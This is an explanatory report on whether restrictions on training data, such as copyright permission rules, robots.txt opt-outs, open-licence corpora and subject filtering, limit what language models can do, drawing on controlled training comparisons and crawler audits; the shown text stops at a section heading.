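# Do restrictions on training data limit what AI models can do?

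## What a data restriction is and how to tell whether it limits a model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text. A data restriction is any rule, legal or voluntary, that keeps certain material out of a model's training data. Governments write some of these rules, publishers ask for others, and AI companies adopt some on their own. Some rules are meant to get authors paid, while others are meant to keep knowledge of weapons out of chatbots. A restriction limits what a model can do only if the model can't get the same ability from another source, and people disagree about how often that is the case.

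The best-known version of the disagreement concerns copyright. In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, held an inquiry into large language models and asked how developers might build them without copyrighted data. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, replied in its *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024) that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models" that way, because copyright covers so much, including blog posts, forum posts, photographs, scraps of code and government documents. (Government documents are covered in Britain, but text by US federal employees is in the public domain.) OpenAI wrote that training only on public-domain books and drawings from more than a century ago might make "an interesting experiment" but would not meet the needs of today's citizens. The submission is dated 5 December 2023 and reached the press in January 2024.

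Ed Newton-Rex, who took the other side, had resigned from Stability AI because it trained on creators' work without asking them. He then founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models whose developers do ask. In *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, an early 2024 interview in Scientific American, he said he knew of no large language model that could qualify for certification. He blamed a race for size and funding, and developers' feeling that they could get away with scraping. By March, Fairly Trained had certified one, KL3M, from 273 Ventures. In *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters*, Fairly Trained said there is "no fundamental reason" why developers of language models can't respect creators' rights.

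Both claims could be true, because OpenAI was talking about the leading models of the day and Newton-Rex about whether anyone can build a language model fairly at all. KL3M answers his question but not OpenAI's. The claims also concern different restrictions. Fairly Trained accepts copyrighted text under licence, and OpenAI listed licensed material among its own three sources of training data, so a developer could use a great deal of copyrighted work and still satisfy Newton-Rex. OpenAI's example of century-old books also leaves out recent writing whose owners let anyone use it. In 2025 Engadget's *It turns out you can train AI models without copyrighted material* cited a model trained on such text as a counterexample to OpenAI, though that model matched one Meta had released in 2023.

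OpenAI later made a weaker claim. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), the company warned that giving owners an easy way to refuse could put most copyrighted data out of reach, that only the richest firms with large data stores would then cope, and that compliance costs might leave Britain with less capable models than other countries have. The Lords committee still urged the government in March 2026 to reject the broad copyright exception that OpenAI wanted, according to PPC Land (2026). The claim that restrictions make models "less capable" is better to debate than the claim that they make them "impossible", because researchers can measure it.

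### How a model gets its abilities

A language model is a program containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set them by training the model in stages, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer assembles a corpus, a huge collection of text, and a program splits it into tokens, the units a model reads, which average about three-quarters of an English word. The model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token. When it predicts badly, the training algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns far more than spelling and grammar, because learning some chemistry, for example, helps it predict how a sentence in a chemistry textbook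 continues. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) write in *The Common Pile v0.1* that models learn both the structure of language and broad knowledge about the world during pretraining.

The result, a base model, is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. The later stages of training, called post-training, turn it into one. Developers show the model examples of good answers, reward answers that human raters prefer, and reward correct solutions to problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics or programming exercises.

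Most disputes over data concern pretraining, which uses the copied web pages and books. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 gains in capability had come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Post-training can use exercises that a computer marks, which don't require permission from novelists. A model may therefore lose some capability in pretraining and recover it later, and a study that stops after pretraining would not measure the recovery.

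Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A model's score comes out too high if its training corpus contained the test questions, a problem known as data contamination. This could especially distort comparisons between restricted and unrestricted models, because a larger and less selective corpus is more likely to contain the answers.

### Four kinds of restriction

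A restriction by permission allows material only if the owner agrees, or at least hasn't refused. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* is strict. It requires every piece of training data to be under a contract with a rights holder, under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. Under an opt-out, by contrast, developers may use a website's material unless its owner has posted a machine-readable request, usually in a file called robots.txt, for crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) to stay away.

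These two rules leave very different amounts of text. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) reports that removing every page whose site had opted out by January 2025 cut the tokens in a large web corpus by 8%. Keeping only openly licensed pages would remove nearly everything, since only a small fraction of the web carries an open licence. The description "trained on permitted data" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which rule was used.

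Restrictions by subject remove text on a topic, regardless of who owns it. Developers usually do this through data filtering. Before pretraining, they search the corpus for documents on the topic, such as those that would help someone build a weapon, and delete them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls these techniques promising but notes that it is hard to catch every harmful document in such a large corpus.

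Other rules depend on which model produced a text. Many AI companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train other models. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which describes software for generating safety training data, lists this as a practical difficulty, because the developer has to find a model whose licence allows training on its outputs. Kandpal and colleagues kept model-written text out of their corpus because nobody has yet settled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can carry an open licence.

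Some rules only require disclosure. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the European Union requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This rule lets developers keep every document in the corpus, but it still belongs with the other restrictions because it may lead developers to remove material. A publisher who learns what went into a model can ask for money or sue, and a developer who expects this may leave the material out. OpenAI made roughly this complaint in its 2025 response, saying that rights-holders wanted the European disclosure rules mainly as leverage for licensing deals and lawsuits.

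### Two gaps

There are two reasonable ways to measure how much worse a model is when its developer obeys a data restriction. Much of the confusion in this area comes from quoting one measure as if it were the other.

The controlled way is to train two models that differ only in their data. Let $S(N, D)$ be the benchmark score of a model with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ tokens. The equal-budget gap is

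$$G_{\text{equal}}(N, D) = S_{\text{unrestricted}}(N, D) - S_{\text{restricted}}(N, D).$$

Fan and colleagues measured this for website opt-outs and called it the "data compliance gap". They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Averaged over ten benchmarks of general knowledge, the unrestricted model scored 42.5 and the restricted one 42.8, a gap of −0.3. The minus sign comes from a single benchmark, Winogrande, and without it the gap is about +0.3, so the result doesn't show that opt-outs improve models. A difference is also hard to detect in models this small. Both scored 32.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where blind guessing earns 25. Models that are mostly guessing will get similar scores almost regardless of their training data.

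The other way is to look at what people have actually built. Let $A$ be the set of all models in existence and $R$ the set of those whose developers kept to the restriction. The best-effort gap is

$$G_{\text{best}} = \max_{m \in A} S(m) - \max_{m \in R} S(m).$$

Since every model in $R$ is also in $A$, this gap can't be negative. It changes whenever someone releases a model that beats the current best in either set. OpenAI in effect told the Lords that the best-effort gap for copyrighted works is large and bound to stay large. KL3M's certificate showed only that $R$ contains a language model.

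The two gaps can differ widely in size. Suppose the whole web yields 20 trillion usable tokens and a permission rule leaves 2 trillion of them.

| Invented example | Parameters | Training tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, unrestricted | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 50 |
| Small model, restricted | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 49 |
| Best model anyone has built | 400 billion | 20 trillion | 85 |
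| Best model built under the rule | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 60 |

For the small models, the equal-budget gap is 50 − 49 = 1 point. Training these models takes only half the text in the permitted corpus, so the restricted developer does not run out. The best-effort gap is 85 − 60 = 25 points.

The rule accounts for only part of the 25-point gap. Suppose someone trained the 400-billion-parameter model under the rule with the same budget of 20 trillion tokens, by repeating the 2 trillion permitted tokens ten times, and it scored 78. The equal-budget gap at the top of the market would then be 85 − 78 = 7 points. The other 18 points would be due to the people who chose to obey the rule having less money or weaker post-training than the people who didn't, and not to the data.

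In practice, nobody has a figure like the 78. Getting one would require training a second frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its date, purely for comparison, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The available evidence consists of equal-budget gaps from small models, which may miss a shortage that only affects large models, and best-effort gaps, which mix the effect of the rule with the effect of the developer's wealth. In the invented case, the true effect of the rule lay between the two gaps.

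### Three tests

A gap also doesn't explain itself. A restriction might cost nothing because developers ignore it, or because they found the same thing elsewhere, and these call for quite different responses. Three questions separate the cases:

1. Do developers obey the restriction?
2. Does a substitute exist, that is, another source from which a model can gain the ability that the missing material would have given it?
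3. Does the substitute supply the ability in question?

A restriction limits a model if the answer to the first is yes and the answer to either of the others is no.

Compliance with a data restriction is hard to check. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, point out that one developer's use of a dataset doesn't stop others from using it, that datasets are easy to copy and that their use is hard to detect. Large computing clusters are easier to detect, but *The Conscience Fallacy* notes that they show that training took place, not what the model trained on. Fairly Trained relies on developers' written answers, and Newton-Rex told Scientific American that much of the process was "trust-based". Honest developers can also miss restricted text. After Fan and colleagues removed the sites that had opted out, the corpus still contained passages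 from the New York Times, often because other sites had republished them.

The possible substitutes for restricted data are the text that remains after opt-outs, openly licensed and public-domain collections, repeated passes over the same text, synthetic data (training text that a model wrote or rewrote), and distillation (training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher). Some of these are also restricted. For example, a developer who has given up unlicensed books might turn to distillation, but the teacher's terms of use may forbid it. So whether a substitute exists can depend on how many rules apply at once.

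Researchers who want to govern AI through data disagree most about whether restricting data would limit models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that data will probably not be the main obstacle to progress, because synthetic data has begun to work well. It adds that a key source of data may prove necessary in particular fields, and that regulating that source would then be effective. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that data is the more durable thing to regulate, because small models with the right dataset can match much larger ones. But if a small, well-chosen dataset is enough, a regulator has to keep every such dataset away from every developer, which is difficult because a small file is much easier to hide than a copy of the web.

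The third test is needed because a substitute may restore one skill but not another. Fan and colleagues found that honouring opt-outs caused almost no loss in general knowledge but a noticeable loss in medicine, where big publishers had withdrawn their pages. An average over ten general benchmarks would hide the loss in medicine.

Whether a working substitute is welcome also depends on the kind of restriction. Under a permission rule, the developer hopes that other text will make up for the missing book, and the book's author need not object if it does. Under a subject rule, a working substitute means that the rule has failed, because the developer deleted the weapons documents to keep the model from learning the subject at all. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that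 has passed a filter, and how much of that data it would take. Hacking is a difficult subject to restrict because defending a computer system takes largely the same knowledge as attacking one.

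## What models lose when website opt-outs are honoured

Website opt-outs have the most direct evidence of any restriction, because researchers have trained matching models with and without the text that opt-outs remove. That evidence needs careful reading, because an opt-out is only a request and misses many copies of the text it is meant to protect. Opt-outs may also cover much more text now than when the researchers ran the comparison.

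### How robots.txt works

Websites put their opt-out requests in robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of the site. Martijn Koster proposed the format in 1994 to stop crawlers from overwhelming web servers. It stayed an informal convention until September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. That month, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes voluntary technical standards, published a formal version, according to Chang and He (2025) in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*.

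A site's robots.txt file contains groups of rules, each of which names a crawler, or uses an asterisk for all crawlers, and lists the parts of the site that the crawler should stay out of. A newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of OpenAI's training data but in Google's search results can write a group for GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, that disallows the whole site. A crawler named in the file follows its own group and ignores the asterisk group. If the file has no asterisk group, a crawler that the newspaper has never heard of may read everything.

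The large AI companies now use different names for crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that index pages for search, and fetchers that open a page because a user asked about it, so a site can refuse training and still appear in AI search results. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) also quotes the robots.txt standard's warning that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler that ignores the file can still collect the site's pages unless the owner has also set up the server to block it.

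A crawler reads robots.txt when it visits a site, so a new opt-out affects only later visits. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008, or a cleaned extract such as FineWeb-Edu, which keeps English pages that a classifier rates as educational, rather than crawling the web afresh. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt at each visit, but if a newspaper blocked it in 2023, the archive still holds whatever it copied from that newspaper in 2015.

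Retroactive filtering applies current opt-outs to text that has already been collected. The developer lists AI crawlers, downloads the current robots.txt file of every site in the corpus, and deletes all documents from sites that now refuse those crawlers. Fan and colleagues found their 8% loss of tokens by doing this with robots.txt files from January 2025. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss language model built on text filtered in the same way, reports a loss of about 8% in English and 4% in other languages.

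### How many sites opt out

Before 2023, hardly anyone used robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues audited the sites behind several large training corpora. *terms.txt* (2026) reports their main finding that, between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers grew from covering almost no tokens to covering more than 5% of all tokens and more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained sites.

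Newer counts seem inconsistent because they cover different sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the world's most visited sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) covers every site that Common Crawl had recently listed under the national domains of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Mehri and colleagues sampled the websites of startups.

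| Date | Sites | Share opting out |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Thousand most visited | 25.2% (GPTBot) |
| September 2025 | Million most visited | 10.6% (GPTBot) |
| September 2025 | 3,668 news outlets | 34.2% (GPTBot) |
| October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five EU countries | 0.7% to 3.8%, depending on the country |
| October 2026 | 569 startups | 3.2% (any training crawler) |

Big publishers opt out, but most other site owners don't. In Lawenda's data, sites on a popularity list were between 3.6 and 13 times as likely to opt out as unlisted ones. The growth in opt-outs among popular sites may also have slowed. Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, found in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) that 12.7% of 11,100 top pages blocked AI crawlers by name, a little above the 2025 figure for the top million.

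Many owners of small sites that opt out never chose to do so. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, switched on a "no AI training" line by default in late summer 2026, and that line accounts for 78% of all Czech opt-outs. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Where owners have to switch on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% do.

Lawenda also found that counts of opt-outs based on Common Crawl are too low, because sites that block its crawler rarely appear in its lists. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.3% of sites opted out, compared with 2.9% of those on the Common Crawl list.

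None of these figures measures how much text the opt-outs cover. A national newspaper and a shop selling phone cases each count as one site, but a language model can learn far more from the newspaper.

### Whether crawlers obey

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports the best test of whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt files. Researchers built two websites, one with a file that barred all crawlers and the other with a file that barred AI crawlers by name. Over six months from September 2024, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed the file, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, downloaded the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, but obeyed it when the researchers prompted a visit.

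Small third-party tools that fetch web pages for chatbots behaved much worse. Of 23 that the researchers tested, 20 never looked at robots.txt.

Industry figures from TollBit sound more alarming, but they combine training crawlers with bots that retrieve pages to answer questions. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3%, and Digiday reports that TollBit's figure for the fourth quarter was 30%. TollBit makes money by helping publishers charge bots, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. According to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while the retrieval bots grew by about a third. The overall bypass rate could therefore have risen even if no training crawler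 ignored robots.txt more often.

Some companies openly treat training crawlers differently from bots that fetch pages for users. OpenAI's documentation says that site owners can refuse GPTBot but that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person asked for the page. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, while Anthropic says that all its bots obey robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations without filtering them, a page that the fetcher added to a chat can still end up in the training data.

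The large Western companies' training crawlers mostly seem to obey robots.txt. But obeying it on the next visit doesn't require a developer to delete pages it already has, and outsiders can't see whether the developers of leading models filter their old copies. Fan and colleagues tested the stricter practice of deleting those copies.

### The controlled comparison

Fan and colleagues made two versions of FineWeb-Edu, one complete and one without the sites that had opted out. The sites that lost the most documents were mainly news, science and technology, and health sites. The overall mix of topics hardly changed, with news articles and science pages making up slightly less of the filtered version and personal blogs slightly more.

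The researchers also trained a third model to see what would happen if the whole news industry opted out. They trained it on the filtered version of the data with 1,158 news publishers also removed, which cut the tokens by roughly another 4%.

| Training text | Average of ten benchmarks | Winogrande | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Opt-outs honoured | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
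| Opt-outs honoured, news removed | 42.8 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

(Fan and colleagues print 42.6 as the third model's average, but their ten scores for it average 42.75.)

The restricted models' slight lead comes from Winogrande, a benchmark in which the model chooses which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, so blind guessing scores about 50. Removing WebMD and the New York Times from the training data has no obvious connection to this skill. But a gain of 5.3 points on one of ten benchmarks raises the average by half a point, which is more than the difference between the first two models.

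The unrestricted model's lead of 0.3 points on the other nine benchmarks is also weak evidence that opt-outs reduce performance. The third model was trained on the narrowest selection of text and still matches the unrestricted model on those nine. If opt-outs had lowered the score by 0.3 points, removing the news as well shouldn't have raised it again. Honouring opt-outs went with a lower score on five benchmarks, a higher score on three and a tie on two. Fan and colleagues report one training run for each version, so there is no direct estimate of how much scores vary between runs of the same model. The results fit opt-outs making no difference to general knowledge in models of this size, but they also fit a real loss of a few tenths of a point, which a single run per version can't detect.

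The design does not test whether having less text overall harms a model. FineWeb-Edu contains trillions of tokens and each model trained on 100 billion, so the restricted model never ran short. A developer who needs every available token would also have 8% less to train on.

### Where losses showed up

Fan and colleagues also ran the models on Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts factual questions by type. The restricted model did noticeably worse on two types: facts from tables, lists and databases, and claims subtly altered to fool a model. The researchers suggest that the missing science and medical sites contained many tables, and that news articles help a model spot false claims. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested separately. Performance did not drop on questions about recent events and political claims, where one would expect newspapers to matter most, even after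 all 1,158 publishers were removed.

The clearest loss was in medicine, and it appeared in a different kind of experiment. Training a new model for every subject would have been too expensive, so the researchers took a model trained only on permitted text and varied just the final stage of its training. In one version, that stage also used only permitted text. In the others, they restored some of the removed sites, from news, medicine, or maths and science, in the same proportions as in the original corpus. In the longer runs, the model was trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens before a final stage of 100 billion tokens.

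| Final stretch (1.7 trillion tokens in all) | PubMedQA | Pinocchio, public health and science |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted text only | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| With news sites | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| With maths and science sites | 61.6 | 45.6 |
| With medical sites | 63.0 | 46.9 |

PubMedQA tests models on questions about biomedical research papers. Restoring news or maths sites shouldn't help models answer these, and each changed the score by only 0.2 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Restoring medical sites changed it by 1.6 points. On the Pinocchio questions, medical sites added 2.4 points and maths and science sites added 1.1. The contrast is less sharp, but some of those questions are about science.

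The removed medical text came from only nine sites, including WebMD, the journal publisher BioMed Central and the journals of the American Medical Association. Together they hold about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 0.2% of a filtered corpus of 4.5 trillion, yet this text had a measurable effect. The ten news sites that the researchers restored hold only about 1 billion tokens, and the maths sites 1.4 billion. Medicine may therefore stand out partly because the researchers restored far more medical text, and not only because medical knowledge is harder to find elsewhere.

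The shorter runs, of 100 billion tokens in all, gave different results. Putting the medical sites back left PubMedQA slightly lower, at 57.0 against 57.4, and raised the Pinocchio score by only 0.6. One explanation is that a model needs a lot of general training before it can use specialist text. If so, small and short experiments will tend to miss specialist losses. However, Fan and colleagues say that the gap on the Pinocchio benchmark as a whole became less prominent with longer training. Broad gaps could close while a specialist one opens, but two training lengths are too few to establish a trend.

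### Remembering the New York Times

A newspaper that opts out may care more about whether a chatbot can recite its articles than about benchmark averages. Fan and colleagues gave each model the first 256 tokens of 12,800 New York Times articles and compared its continuations with the real ones. The longest matching passage averaged 23.1 on their scale for the model trained on everything and 21.3 for the model trained with opt-outs honoured. When the models had to pick the true continuation of a passage from four options, the first scored 50.6 and the second 48.6.

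These drops are small, partly because a model this size doesn't memorise much. Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 31.0 and 63.8 on the same two tests. Recall could probably fall further in larger models, although nobody has checked.

According to Fan and colleagues, the restricted model also learned less of what the articles reported. It answered 27.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, against 28.9% for the unrestricted model. This evidence is weak, because guessing among the four options earns 25%, and with 1,000 questions chance shifts each score by about 1.4 points, which is as large as the whole difference. The drop in recall has better support, because it appears on several measures and with openings of different lengths.

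### Why so little went missing

The most likely explanation is redundancy. Most facts appear on many web pages, and a model can learn a fact from any of them. When a newspaper reports an election result, other outlets, encyclopaedias and blogs cover it too, so deleting the newspaper removes one statement out of hundreds. The newspaper's exact sentences are much rarer, so deleting them reduces a model's ability to reproduce the wording more than its knowledge of the facts.

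Fan and colleagues checked how much exact text survived by searching both versions of the corpus for 50-grams that also appear on three of the removed sites. A 50-gram is a run of 50 consecutive words or word pieces.

| Site | Documents with a match, complete corpus | Documents with a match, opt-outs honoured |
|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% |
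| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% |

When the filter removed the New York Times website, the share of documents containing a passage from the newspaper fell by only a quarter, because many republished copies remained. For Medical Xpress, a health news site, the share fell by less than a tenth, because the site republishes many university press releases and agency reports that are available elsewhere.

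The table overstates how much of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, remains after filtering. The matches there were mostly passages that users had quoted from elsewhere, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The poem remains in the filtered data, but the answer that quoted it may not. For news, the table probably understates how many facts remain, since a rewritten report contains the same facts but shares no 50-gram with the original.

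Results from longer training also suggest that models can learn facts reported in the news from other sources. After 1.7 trillion permitted tokens, a restricted model answered 30.2% of the New York Times questions correctly, slightly more than the unrestricted model did after 100 billion. Adding news sites back at the end of training didn't help (30.1%). DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese model, answered 91.7% correctly without being shown the articles. However, it may have trained on some of them, and since it also wrote the questions, it may be good at spotting the wrong answers.

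If repetition on other sites limits what models lose from opt-outs, they should lose most where few sites repeat the information. That describes specialist medicine much better than general news. Most of the bloggers and small outlets that copy or rewrite a big publisher's work haven't opted out, but if web hosts began to opt out on their behalf, as Shoptet did for its shops, many of the copies would drop out of the training data at once.

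It also matters which publishers remain. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets that a media-rating site scored highly for factual reporting block GPTBot, against 3.7% of those with low scores. The facts may survive in other people's retellings, but a larger share of the retellings in a filtered corpus will be unreliable. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for a general decline in quality but found none. In FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu is drawn, the average share of text that counts as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

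### What a larger test might find

Fan and colleagues point out that larger models memorise more, and faster, so they might lose rare facts that a 1.5-billion-parameter model would never have learned from either corpus. But larger models also train for longer, on more of the copies, which would shrink the loss. The science results are especially limited, because the study's one science benchmark tests recall of textbook facts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model can't be tested properly on scientific reasoning.

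No one seems to have repeated the experiment at a larger scale. Apertus honours the same opt-outs, but it has no counterpart trained without those restrictions, so it can't be used to measure the performance gap at an equal training budget.

Opt-outs may also remove more text now than they did in January 2025. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample of FineWeb-Edu, more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. The sample covered only the million most visited sites, which opt out more than others, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 8%. A filter run today would probably delete more than 8%, though nobody has published the number.

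Even an up-to-date filter would miss some refusals. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* reports that in October 2024, 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers at the server, and only 2% of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt. A retroactive filter relies on robots.txt, so it would leave old copies of most of those sites in the corpus. This kind of blocking is spreading. Cloudflare carries traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, and since September 2026 it has blocked training crawlers by default from pages with advertisements on newly joined domains, according to PPC Land.

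Some of the restricted text is becoming available again to developers who can pay for it. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites dropped their restrictions on GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, many because their owners had signed licensing deals with the company. The Washington Post and Le Monde now allow OpenAI's crawlers but block those of its competitors. OpenAI can train on their articles with permission, while a university group that honours every opt-out cannot use them.

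## Text that is free to use

Developers who honour opt-outs can still train on most of the web, because most site owners never objected, but those who want permission first have much less text to use and must search for it. The best-documented attempt to collect such text is the Common Pile, 7.6 terabytes of mostly English text and program code from 30 sources, which Kandpal and colleagues released in June 2025. They accepted only openly licensed and public-domain text, then trained models on it to measure how much that rule limited the models' performance.

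### Finding it

Openly licensed text is text whose owner lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The best-known open licences come from Creative Commons, a non-profit. CC BY requires only that users give credit. CC BY-SA, which Wikipedia uses, also requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same licence ("share-alike"). Licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation don't count as open. Public-domain text needs no licence, because its copyright expired or never applied, or because the owner gave it up.

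None of the widely used open licences mentions AI. Most allow use "in all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised", and Kandpal and colleagues rely on that wording. They admit that an author who chose such a licence may never have thought about language models.

Ordinary websites supply little of this text. The researchers searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages with a Creative Commons marker and got many false hits, such as a fully copyrighted article with one freely licensed photo. So they manually checked the 1,000 sites with the most text and kept 537. After cleaning, the text from those sites came to 58 gigabytes.

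Most of the Common Pile comes from sources where text is openly licensed by custom or by law: open-source software, research papers, US patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates, wikis and Stack Exchange. It also includes speech-recognition transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. News sites, which publishers have been closing to crawlers, contributed about 0.3 gigabytes after cleaning.

### Licences that don't hold

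People often put open licences on things they don't own. Someone can upload a television programme to YouTube and label it CC BY, and software that reads the label will accept the transcript. Researchers call this "license laundering", and it is the main reason nobody can build an open corpus just by searching for licence labels.

Kandpal and colleagues used a source only if they were confident that the owner had supplied the licence. For YouTube, they listed more than 2,000 channels that post their own work. They rejected a ready-made set of transcripts called YouTube Commons and a huge catalogue of scientific papers called OpenAlex, whose licence records are known to contain errors. They also excluded wikis that were mostly song lyrics or transcripts.

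A licence on a collection causes a similar problem. FineWeb, for example, has an open licence, but it covers only the collection, and the millions of web pages inside still belong to whoever wrote them. The researchers also found labels that make no sense, such as "Licensed under MIT-ish terms" and "All rights reserved / CC-BY".

Public-domain text is even harder to identify, since it has no licence to look for. A work can be in the public domain in one country but not in another, and Kandpal and colleagues found that only a minority of public-domain works carry a machine-readable mark. All of these checks will miss some mistakes. For example, a US government report is in the public domain, but it may quote a book that isn't.

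### Cleaning and weighting

The researchers used programs to clean the raw text from 30 sources, removing non-English documents, toxic passages and repeated boilerplate, and replacing email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. For scanned books, they scored each document by how common its words are in ordinary English and deleted those with low scores, because bad scans are full of non-words. They then looked for duplicates across all the sources, treating two documents as the same if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams.

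Filtering cut the collection from 7,558 gigabytes to 1,838, or roughly 460 billion tokens. Most of what was removed was program code, because the researchers kept only well-documented code in common languages. The headline figure of 7.6 terabytes is therefore about four times the amount of text available for training.

To decide how often to use each source, the researchers then trained a separate small model on each of the larger sources and compared the scores. A source's size was a poor guide to its quality. In a training run of one trillion tokens, they used the better sources up to six times and included only a quarter of the patents.

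| Source | Raw size (GB) | Cleaned size (GB) | Passes | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 4,775 | 260 | 2 | 13.0% |
| US patents | 1,003 | 661 | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| Research papers (largest set) | 188 | 183 | 6 | 27.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 104 | 90 | 6 | 13.5% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 260 | 58 | 6 | 8.7% |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 91 | 57 | 6 | 8.6% |
| Public-domain books (four collections) | 244 | 137 | 0.25 to 1 | 2.1% |

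With these weights, a trillion-token run contains only a little over 300 billion distinct tokens.

### How other collections draw the line

Three other collections follow similar rules, but they differ on which licences are open enough and on how far to trust a label.

| Corpus | Size (TB) | Share-alike text | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open License Corpus | 0.85 | Accepted | Public-domain text and open-source code |
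| KL3M | 3 | Rejected | Government documents, mostly from the US |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 | Accepted | Old books and newspapers, government documents, science and code, in many languages |
| Common Pile | 7.6 | Accepted | Code, patents and research papers, mostly in English |

The Open License Corpus, built for an earlier model called SILO, has nearly the same rule as the Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues say the corpus breaks that rule by including conversations from Hacker News, a technology forum whose posts have no open licence.

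KL3M, the corpus behind the first language model that Fairly Trained certified, has the strictest rule. In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) apply three tests to each source. They first ask whether the text was free of copyright when it was written. If it wasn't, they ask whether it has since entered the public domain, and if not, whether its licence gives users enough freedom. For example, they use the 1910 edition of Black's Law Dictionary because recent editions are still in copyright.

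The third test rules out all share-alike text, including Wikipedia. Bommarito and colleagues think that anyone who trains on such text would have to release the model under the same licence. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, how a developer could give proper credit, and it told them that a general notice to customers wouldn't be enough. They accept that the foundation's answer doesn't settle the legal question. But if Bommarito and colleagues are right, the Common Pile has a serious problem, because 22% of its training tokens come from Stack Exchange and the Wikimedia sites, which are share-alike.

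Common Corpus, from the French company PleIAs, allows much the same licences as the Common Pile but relies more on licence labels. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, included papers that OpenAlex listed under an open licence and transcripts of about two million YouTube videos marked CC BY. Kandpal and colleagues turned down both sources. Bommarito and colleagues, who have a rival corpus, wrote that even a quick look at Common Corpus turned up a significant quantity of copyrighted or restrictively licensed text, and complained that its makers hadn't explained their checks. The paper by Langlais and colleagues, which came out two months later, explains the checks and says that the vast majority of documents carry a source address and a licence.

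The two collections also differ in how they treat AI-written text. Langlais and colleagues repaired scanning errors with a model built on Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on unlicensed text. On badly damaged pages, the repair model rewrites the passage instead of correcting it. The Common Pile's ban on model-written text would seem to exclude those pages, even though the original books are in the public domain.

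### The same small model on seven corpora

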